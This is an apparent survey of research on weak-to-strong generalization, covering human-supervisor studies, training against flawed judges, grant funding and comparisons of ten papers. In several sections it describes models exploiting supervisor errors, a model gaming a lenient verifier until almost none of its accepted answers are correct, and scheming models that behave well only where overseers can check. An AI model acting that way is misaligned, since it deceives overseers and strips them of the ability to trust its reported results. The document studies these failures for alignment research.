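Refinement improved the model quickly over two rounds. DPO improved it slowly when a strong penalty kept it close to its starting point. With a weak penalty, the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off. GPT-4o scored the results.

In one case, a worker had explained "random forest" as a kind of woodland missing from maps. The model described the machine-learning method, and another worker chose its answer. Workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the instructions. Ye and colleagues take this as confirmation that students can surpass human supervisors. The result shows that the student was sometimes better, but it could still have been worse on average.

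The workers were also weak only at writing answers. DPO's results with human comparisons most resembled those from simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that judging these responses was easy even in under a minute. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of time may produce different errors from a lack of ability. Schoolchildren, whom Burns and colleagues had suggested using, would be a better test because they would make mistakes even if they had all day.

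Other work on written answers uses models as supervisors. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) combines several weak models and estimates probabilities for each token instead of each label. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trains strong models on the written reasoning of much smaller ones. The students surpassed their teachers, and some also beat the same strong model trained directly by reinforcement learning. The teachers had already learned to reason in a structured way, which mattered more than their accuracy. So a human overseer who can lay out an argument but often gets the conclusion wrong might still be useful.

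### Training hard against a weak judge

Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models and asked others to test whether an assistant trained against a reward model would exploit that model's mistakes.

In simulations by Ye and colleagues, a small model supplied both the example answers and the comparisons between answers. On mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following, students trained on the example answers beat their supervisor. Further training on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO) helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the students worse. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, the student exploited errors in the comparisons, and when it was strong, the student couldn't change enough to unlearn mistakes from its earlier training. DPO did work on the mathematics task when the comparisons were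 perfect. Ye and colleagues say their finding may not apply to methods that use a separate reward model, which DPO does not.

Reinforcement learning against a flawed judge can fail much more severely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), researchers trained a model to satisfy a checker that accepted many wrong answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Anyone watching only the acceptance rate would have thought the training was working. The same thing happened in all five runs, though this was a harsh test because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start.

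Rahman and colleagues also tried replacing the answer key with rewards that need no outside labels. Rewarding a model for being certain made performance collapse in every setting. Rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer helped only models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps as it settled on a single output.

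Wen and colleagues had more success with the chat assistant they trained using ICM's labels. But the strong model itself produced those labels, so we can't infer from the result how a reward model trained on a weak supervisor's labels would hold up.

Optimisation also produces responses unlike those the reward model has seen, and Le and colleagues found that unfamiliar responses may be a problem even before any optimisation. Their method penalises a student for moving its internal activity far from that of the pretrained model. One Qwen reward model trained this way beat its weak teacher by 0.33 points on new examples from the dataset it was trained on and by 4.69 points on a second dataset, but scored 2.61 points below the teacher on a third. All three datasets were about helpfulness.

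### Which flaws later work has repaired

| Flaw, assumption or request | What researchers tried | What they found | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation saliency | Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the question | Almost no gain over the supervisor | Pretrain a student on its supervisor's writing |
| Pretraining leakage | Burns and colleagues used image models; Rahman and colleagues used tasks that are rare in pretraining | Image students still gained; models tolerated fewer wrong labels on rare tasks | Test language models on knowledge they didn't get from human text |
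| Human supervisors | Ye and colleagues used hurried online workers | Refining the workers' answers helped more than DPO | Use supervisors who lack the ability, not just the time |
| Generative tasks | Ye and colleagues tried mathematics, code and instructions; *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* tried reasoning | Students beat weak models that supervised them | Try long, open-ended work |
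| Optimisation pressure | Ye and colleagues used DPO with weak comparisons; *Verifier Errors in RLVR* used a flawed checker | Little or no gain from DPO; correctness collapsed with the checker | Run reinforcement learning against a reward model that has a high PGR |
| Prompting may benefit more from leakage than fine-tuning does | Burns and colleagues compared the two on seven language tasks | Prompting caught up in the largest models | Repeat the comparison on tasks absent from pretraining |
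| No deception in base models | *Super(ficial)-alignment* gave students a conflicting goal | New errors fell where the supervisor was unsure | Use a student trained to underperform deliberately |
| The concept is natural to the model | Canavan and colleagues added misleading features | Unsupervised methods often followed those features | Add weak labels to the same data |
| Moderate capability gap | Burns and colleagues varied model size | PGR rose with student size on language tasks and fell in chess | Find a way to measure the gap between people and models |

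The easiest requests to meet have received the most attention. Generative tasks need only a different dataset, and several groups have tried them. Human supervisors cost money, and a student model with detailed knowledge of its supervisor would require new pretraining. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* aims to work with human labels, but leaves annotators' biases and differences in expertise to further research.

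### A phenomenon, a technique or a test

Some researchers object to calling weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique. They see it as something that happens when a strong model learns what a weaker teacher was trying to convey. They argue that a technique would have to specify how people produce the labels and what the strong model does with them, and that without those details, "use weak-to-strong generalization" amounts to hoping that the model will generalize well.

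The original paper partly supports this view. Burns and colleagues introduce "weak-to-strong generalization" as the name of a phenomenon, and say that researchers can use their setup to compare oversight methods as well as generalization methods. In an appendix, though, they list weak-to-strong techniques beside RLHF as ways to align a model. Wen and colleagues later use the term even more broadly, calling unsupervised elicitation a special case of it although their method has no weak supervisor.

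The confidence loss and bootstrapping are specific techniques, but it would be clearer to name them individually, since evidence that one technique works is not evidence for the others.

Ansh takes a different view in the LessWrong post *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which uses "scalable oversight" more narrowly, for methods that strengthen the supervisor. These methods improve the labels, while weak-to-strong methods improve what the student learns from imperfect labels. Ansh argues that researchers should combine the two approaches and compare them with each other, because a developer cares only about how good the trained model is. In one combination Ansh suggests, a person asks the model to criticise two responses, picks the better one and states how confident they are. A reward model then trains on the confident choices, or on all of them with a confidence loss.

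This is a strong argument about evaluation, because a sandwiching experiment can score either approach on the same task. Ansh accepts that there was a practical reason to study them separately. A GPT-2-level supervisor can't follow a debate, and using a supervisor that can leaves a smaller gap between supervisor and model to study. Later experiments with hybrid methods partly support this, because debate confused a small supervisor and a single debate barely helped a larger one. One reader of the post asked for an experiment testing a combined method against each of its parts.

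Another reader doubted that the approaches are equally good when a model is scheming, meaning that it deliberately works against its overseers. Ansh proposes testing this case by having a red team train copies of the model to defeat a method, while a blue team has to make the method work anyway. The reader expected some oversight methods to pass this test, but no weak-to-strong methods. This seems plausible, since weak-to-strong methods rely on how the model generalises, which the red team controls. Ansh had already noted that the test may be too harsh on methods that examine a model's internal activity, because the red team could alter that activity in ways a real schemer probably couldn't. But Ansh sees no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a scheming model.

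A third commenter suggests that when the student can't tell which of several things its supervisor wants, it could devise test cases that distinguish them and are simple enough for the supervisor to label. For instance, it might detect that the supervisor prefers a response only because of subtle flattery, and treat that preference as a mistake to avoid. The proposal addresses imitation directly, but it needs a student that already tries to correct its supervisor's mistakes instead of exploiting them.

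The two main views are compatible. Researchers can use the weak-to-strong design to test any fully specified method, including one that improves the labels. A high PGR then counts in favor of the method that achieved it.

### Checking work that has no answer key

Suppose a method reaches 95% accuracy on 20 tasks with known answers, and developers then use it to judge AI-written software that nobody understands. The method will be as accurate on the software only if judging it resembles the 20 tasks in the respects that made the method work. Both disanalogies give reason to doubt this, because people had already written about the test tasks and the student was not especially good at imitating its supervisor.

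sevdeawesome calls this step a leap of faith, and compares the overseers to a 17th-century engineer who must pick the one cooling machine from four modern designs. The engineer might do no better than chance, and studying the drawings for longer wouldn't help much. A superhuman model may also recognise when people have stopped being able to check its answers, which is when a deceptive model would have most reason to change its behavior.

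Errors in the supervision may not be visible during training. When Rahman and colleagues corrupted the mathematics answers used to train Llama, its reward rose along nearly the same curve regardless of how many answers were wrong. Li and Cai make the same point more generally with a pair of situations that differ only in what is true.

Ansh suggests testing on fields that are as hard as the one that matters but easier to check. For example, designing secure cryptography might be about as difficult as alignment research, and people have made more progress on it. Developers could run the test on the model they plan to use, so they wouldn't have to extrapolate from a weaker one. They would still have to extrapolate from one field to another, and Ansh notes that a scheming model could probably tell the fields apart and behave well only in the one that people can check.

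Burns and colleagues list properties of a good student that researchers could measure without knowing the correct answers. The student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, need little change from its pretrained state, and answer related questions consistently. To test consistency, they suggest eliciting several related concepts and checking whether the concepts agree. These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them doesn't show that a method is good, since a student that always believed the professor in Canavan and colleagues' mathematics problems would be perfectly consistent.

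Their plan therefore adds red-teaming and interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings, before anyone relies on the result. Those methods also need validation, and researchers can do some of it now by training models to have hidden flaws and checking whether auditors find them. Experts could also spend weeks checking a small random sample of a model's work. That would catch mistakes that ordinary supervisors miss for lack of time, but not mistakes that even the experts can't detect.

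## Why academic groups took up the design, and what their papers compare

In December 2023, Collin Burns previewed the weak-to-strong paper in a talk to other researchers, a few days before its release. Alignment research at the time either analyzed future problems theoretically, without experiments to correct the analysis, or ran experiments on problems that current models already had. With the new design, researchers could run experiments on a future problem. Burns told the audience that alignment now felt "more like a normal ML problem than probably ever before", and that researchers could still make many easy improvements by applying ideas from neighbouring fields.

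The design appealed to university groups because the experiment needs no human participants, runs on small open models and produces a single score. The first paper had also left a large gap between the student's performance and the ceiling. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) called OpenAI's study "still very preliminary", which would encourage a researcher looking for a project.

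Burns asked for setups that resemble the future problem more closely, better methods, and an understanding of when and why the methods work. In their 2026 paper on pretraining, Yao and colleagues list 16 empirical papers that followed the original. Four study the basic effect, four extend it to new tasks, and eight try to improve the student. They also list 16 theoretical papers, two of which are also among the empirical ones. Their list has no category for making the setup more realistic, which Burns had put first, although Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt made it somewhat more realistic by recruiting human supervisors. A more realistic setup usually costs more and may well lower the score.

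### What a minimal study costs

Suppose a group wants to test a new training method on five datasets. For each dataset, it trains a weak supervisor, a strong ceiling and three students, one each with plain fine-tuning, the 2023 confidence loss and the new method. With three random seeds, that makes 75 training runs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters partly to keep each run under two hours, so two hours is a reasonable upper figure for models of that size.

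For comparison, in the larger of Recchia and colleagues' two human studies, 106 people each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of research per question. The hourly prices below are assumptions.

| | Weak-to-strong study | Study with people |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | 75 runs, at most 150 GPU-hours | 5,088 answers, about 1,700 hours |
| Assumed price | $3 per GPU-hour | $20 per hour |
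| Total | $450 | $34,000 |
| Testing one more method | 15 runs, $90 | 53 more people, $17,000 |

The figures in the first column are correct only if each run fits on one GPU and nothing goes wrong. If tuning and failed attempts multiply the number of runs by ten, the cost rises to $4,500. The second column leaves out the $15 bonus that some participants earned for each correct answer, which at 73% accuracy adds about $525 per person. Neither column includes the researchers' salaries, which are probably the largest expense in both cases.

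Human experiments can be much smaller than this. In the story task of the first sandwiching experiment, five people each answered 200 questions, with a limit of five minutes per question. That is at most 83 hours of work, or about $1,700 in wages at the same rate. But the small sample left Bowman and colleagues with only four usable participants.

The bigger advantage of using models is that the experiment is easier to repeat. If a method fails, the team can change it and run everything again within days. With human participants, the team has to recruit new people or write new questions, because the original participants have already seen the old ones.

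Some weak-to-strong studies still need a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues tested 471 pretraining checkpoints, which took months of cumulative compute time even though they trained only a final linear layer on each. The team, drawn from four universities, could do this because the developers of Pythia and OLMo had published the checkpoints.

### OpenAI's grants

Burns also announced funding in the talk, including more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the next year. OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into a general grants program, which it launched alongside the paper on December 14, 2023. This was probably an improvement, because the prizes would have pushed people toward the paper's setup and score. The grants also covered interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty and other subjects.

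OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes a $10 million grant program, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as a partner. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people new to the field. Applications were due February 18, 2024, about two months after the announcement.

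About 2,700 people applied and 50 received funding, according to the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago's *Research Highlight*. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million, the average grant was $200,000. By the estimate above, that would pay for the computing in more than 40 weak-to-strong studies, even if each used ten times as much as it needed.

Only a few of the funded projects can be traced to the weak-to-strong design:

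- **Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora**, at TTIC and Princeton, received a joint grant in April 2024 to study the theory of weak-to-strong generalization and design new algorithms. In 2025 both were among the authors of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, one of the theoretical papers that Yao and colleagues cite. The subject matches the grant, though that alone doesn't prove the grant paid for it.
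- **Chien-Ju Ho**, at Washington University in St. Louis, received $133,000 from OpenAI to study weak human supervision in chess. Ballard, in *Can weak human supervision train superhuman models?*, doesn't name the grants program, but the amount and subject fit. Ho's preliminary finding was that when training data are scarce, games by low-skill players are more useful than games by high-skill players. This uses real people's mistakes, which most of the follow-on papers don't.

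Yu Meng at the University of Virginia also won a grant. UVA Engineering describes Meng's research as developing new training methods for aligning advanced AI, but that description is too general to show whether the research involves this design.

In May 2024, a month after Li and Arora's award, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate superalignment team, the group behind the program. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and in August Fortune (2024) listed Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among further departures. All five were among the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors. So within nine months, newcomers whom OpenAI had recruited to the subject were extending the experiment, while many of its designers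 had left the company.

OpenAI later gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI stresses that the money creates no new program and doesn't affect how the institute selects projects. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* covers another later initiative, this one for individual researchers.

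### What later funders ask for

Other funders still list the design as a research topic, but they tend to want harder versions of it. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* includes weak-to-strong methods among "established subproblems", separate from new questions on which the institute knows of no prior work. The institute is particularly interested in methods that give a useful training signal on tasks that are long or otherwise hard to supervise, and it separately asks for reward models where human labels are expensive. Repeating the experiment on public datasets with yes-or-no answers would meet neither request. The Alignment Project has more than £27 million in total and typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project. Applications have closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

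Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a research agenda for 2026, asks when weaker supervisors can train stronger systems and where this fails. It suggests studying larger gaps in capability, misleading labels, and models that act strategically. Schmidt Sciences offers funding in two tiers, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million. It is also considering grouping projects on superhuman oversight, with shared computing. If the grouped teams also agreed on models and datasets, their results would be much easier to compare than most results so far.

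FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists a smaller grant for a project by Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley. The project uses weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of existing superhuman chess and Go programs.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* covers both weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization, and lists work that combines them as a special interest. These suggestions come with no funding, but they may still influence what people work on, since academics who want a laboratory to use their results will read them.

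Despite this encouragement, few people seem to work on the subject full-time. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers and lists four papers for the year. Yao and colleagues' much longer list covers several years. Both sources are consistent with many groups writing one or two papers and then moving on, though neither proves it.

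### Ten papers side by side

The table below covers nine of the 16 empirical papers that Yao and colleagues list, plus their own paper. The other seven include work on written reasoning, on training several capabilities at once and on combining supervisors' answers token by token. The last column gives the main comparison in each paper.

| Paper | What changed | Supervisor → student | Tasks | Score | Compared with |
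|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (2024) | Images; weight on the student's answer varies | Small image classifiers → larger ones | CIFAR-100, ImageNet and others | Accuracy | Plain distillation, 2023 confidence loss |
| Sang and colleagues (2024) | Several supervisors vote | GPT-2 Small or Medium → Large or XL | SciQ | Accuracy | One supervisor |
| Liu and Alahi (2024) | Specialist supervisors | AlexNet → DINO | ImageNet, DomainNet | PGR | One general supervisor |
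| *Super(ficial)-alignment* | A conflicting goal | GPT-2 → models up to Llama 3 70B | Harmlessness | Accuracy, deception score | Same student without the conflict |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) | Training for a specific property | Pythia → larger Pythia | Fairness, robustness, privacy | One measure per property | Special training for neither model, one or both |
| Goel and colleagues (2025) | Similarity of the two models | 12 pairs | 15 language tasks | Gain over the untrained student | Strong model trained on correct labels |
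| Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) | Bounds on error and calibration | GPT-2 and Pythia models | Harmlessness | Accuracy, calibration error | Supervisors and students of other sizes |
| Lang, Huang and Li (2025) | Supervisors read debates | Qwen-7B → Qwen-14B | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA, preferences | Accuracy, PGR | Plain fine-tuning, 2023 confidence loss |
| Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) | Student's answers replace weak ones | Small models or hurried people → models up to 70B | Mathematics, code, instructions | Task scores, GPT-4o's grades | Preference optimisation |
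| Yao and colleagues (2026) | Amount of pretraining | Pythia-1B → 6.9B; OLMo-1B → 7B | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Accuracy | The supervisor, at each checkpoint |

None of these main comparisons is between two methods from follow-on papers. Guo and colleagues and Lang, Huang and Li compare their methods with the 2023 confidence loss, and the other papers use simpler baselines or don't propose a method. The confidence loss is not a demanding baseline. In the talk, Burns called it a proof of concept and said it wasn't meant to be the final method.

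Even where two papers share a dataset, a reader can't rank their methods, because the supervisors differ in strength. Sang and colleagues and Lang, Huang and Li both used SciQ, but one group's smallest supervisor scored 66% and the other's scored 90%, so we can't tell from their results whether voting among GPT-2 models works better than reading debates. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues' supervisor scored 80.4% with a ceiling of 83.5%, while Liu and Alahi used AlexNet models, which are much weaker supervisors. A PGR of 70% would require a gain of only about two points in the first case and many more in the second.

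The three papers on harmlessness seem to be an exception, since they use the same kind of data and two of them use the same model families. Wei Yao and Yong Liu co-wrote all three, which helps them build on their own results but also means that agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

Yao and colleagues also write that their best accuracy matches or beats baselines in earlier studies, including the original one. The comparison with the original study is not very informative, because that study's private preference data contained different questions.

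The zero-shot baseline is often missing where it would help. Goel and colleagues measure improvement over the untrained student, while most of the other language papers measure improvement over the supervisor. DINO and the CIFAR-100 students have no zero-shot baseline to report, because a model can't name categories it has never seen.

Someone in the audience at Burns's talk raised this objection before the paper was published, asking whether the strong model would do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns replied that prompting was competitive with weak-to-strong training for the very largest models but much worse for smaller ones, and that it would probably fail in the future.

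That was a fair answer when the student was GPT-2 XL, but small open models have since improved so much that it no longer holds for them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' Qwen model had a PGR of 76% before any training. With a student like that, a group that left out the zero-shot score could report a PGR above 70% for training that had made the model worse.

Cost can't explain these omissions. By the estimate above, adding a rival method to a five-dataset study takes 15 runs and about $90, and a zero-shot baseline requires no training. Getting another group's code to work is harder, though some groups have made that easier by releasing their code and data, as with *Super(ficial)-alignment*. Ignorance of each other's work doesn't explain the omissions either, since *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* cites at least six other papers on the subject.

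Some direct comparisons of methods are not in the table. Li and colleagues tested Guo and colleagues' loss against the 2023 loss and plain distillation, and the ranking of the three depended on which image collection they used. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares its method with six others. One would want many more results like these before recommending any method.

Ten papers are far too few to estimate how often the literature leaves out a baseline. They also come from one team's reading list, which favours that team's own papers and topics close to pretraining. A paper's main comparison can leave out useful results that are in an appendix. And no reference list includes the experiments that groups abandoned, so the table can't show whether the published gains are typical of all attempts.

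### Whether so many variations are a good thing

The best argument for repeating the experiments with different tasks and models is that results from a single setup can mislead. The original paper found opposite trends in chess and on language tasks, and BoolQ scores depend heavily on the supervisor. Reproducing the basic effect with many different models also makes it unlikely that the effect was specific to OpenAI's models.

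Variations on the experiment also train people. A student who reruns it with a new dataset learns to build a supervisor, measure a ceiling and notice when the gap between them is too small. OpenAI wanted newcomers for this reason. Even if the paper is forgettable, the student may go on to harder work. Academic groups could also continue the research after OpenAI's team broke up.

The case against begins with how easy it is to get a favourable result. Suppose a method does nothing, so that it has a 50% chance of beating the baseline on any one dataset. It will win on all three of a paper's datasets one time in eight. If the researchers try six pairs of models and the results are independent, the chance of a clean sweep on at least one pair is

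1 − (7/8)⁶ = 55%

A group that reports only its best pair can therefore present a useless method as a consistent improvement more often than not. This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher may sincerely conclude that the other five pairs were too similar in ability, or that their students were too small for the method to work. Real results on different pairs are partly correlated, which lowers the probability of a misleading result, but researchers can also choose among datasets, metrics and training lengths, which raises it.

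There is no direct evidence that any of the ten papers did this. EleutherAI's replication reported more fully, stating its exclusions and the methods that failed, but it came out on the group's own website. Conferences have accepted other work on the design. Yao and colleagues' references give a conference for eight of the 16 papers, and for five of those it is the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. Acceptance there doesn't mean that the reviewers wanted positive results, but a table in which the new method does best in every row often helps a paper get accepted.

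Novelty is also easy to achieve with this design. A group that runs the experiment on a new kind of data has no published score to beat. That is reasonable for the first paper in a domain, but it becomes a problem when every group would rather start a new domain than work in an existing one, because ranking methods depends on the second and third papers in a domain.

The two sides disagree less than it might seem, because the arguments for variation are mostly arguments for changing one thing at a time. A paper that used new models but kept an earlier paper's datasets, baselines and best method would test robustness and train a student just as well, and it would also give everyone else a result they could use. Each added method costs $90, so a funder could require papers to include this overlap.
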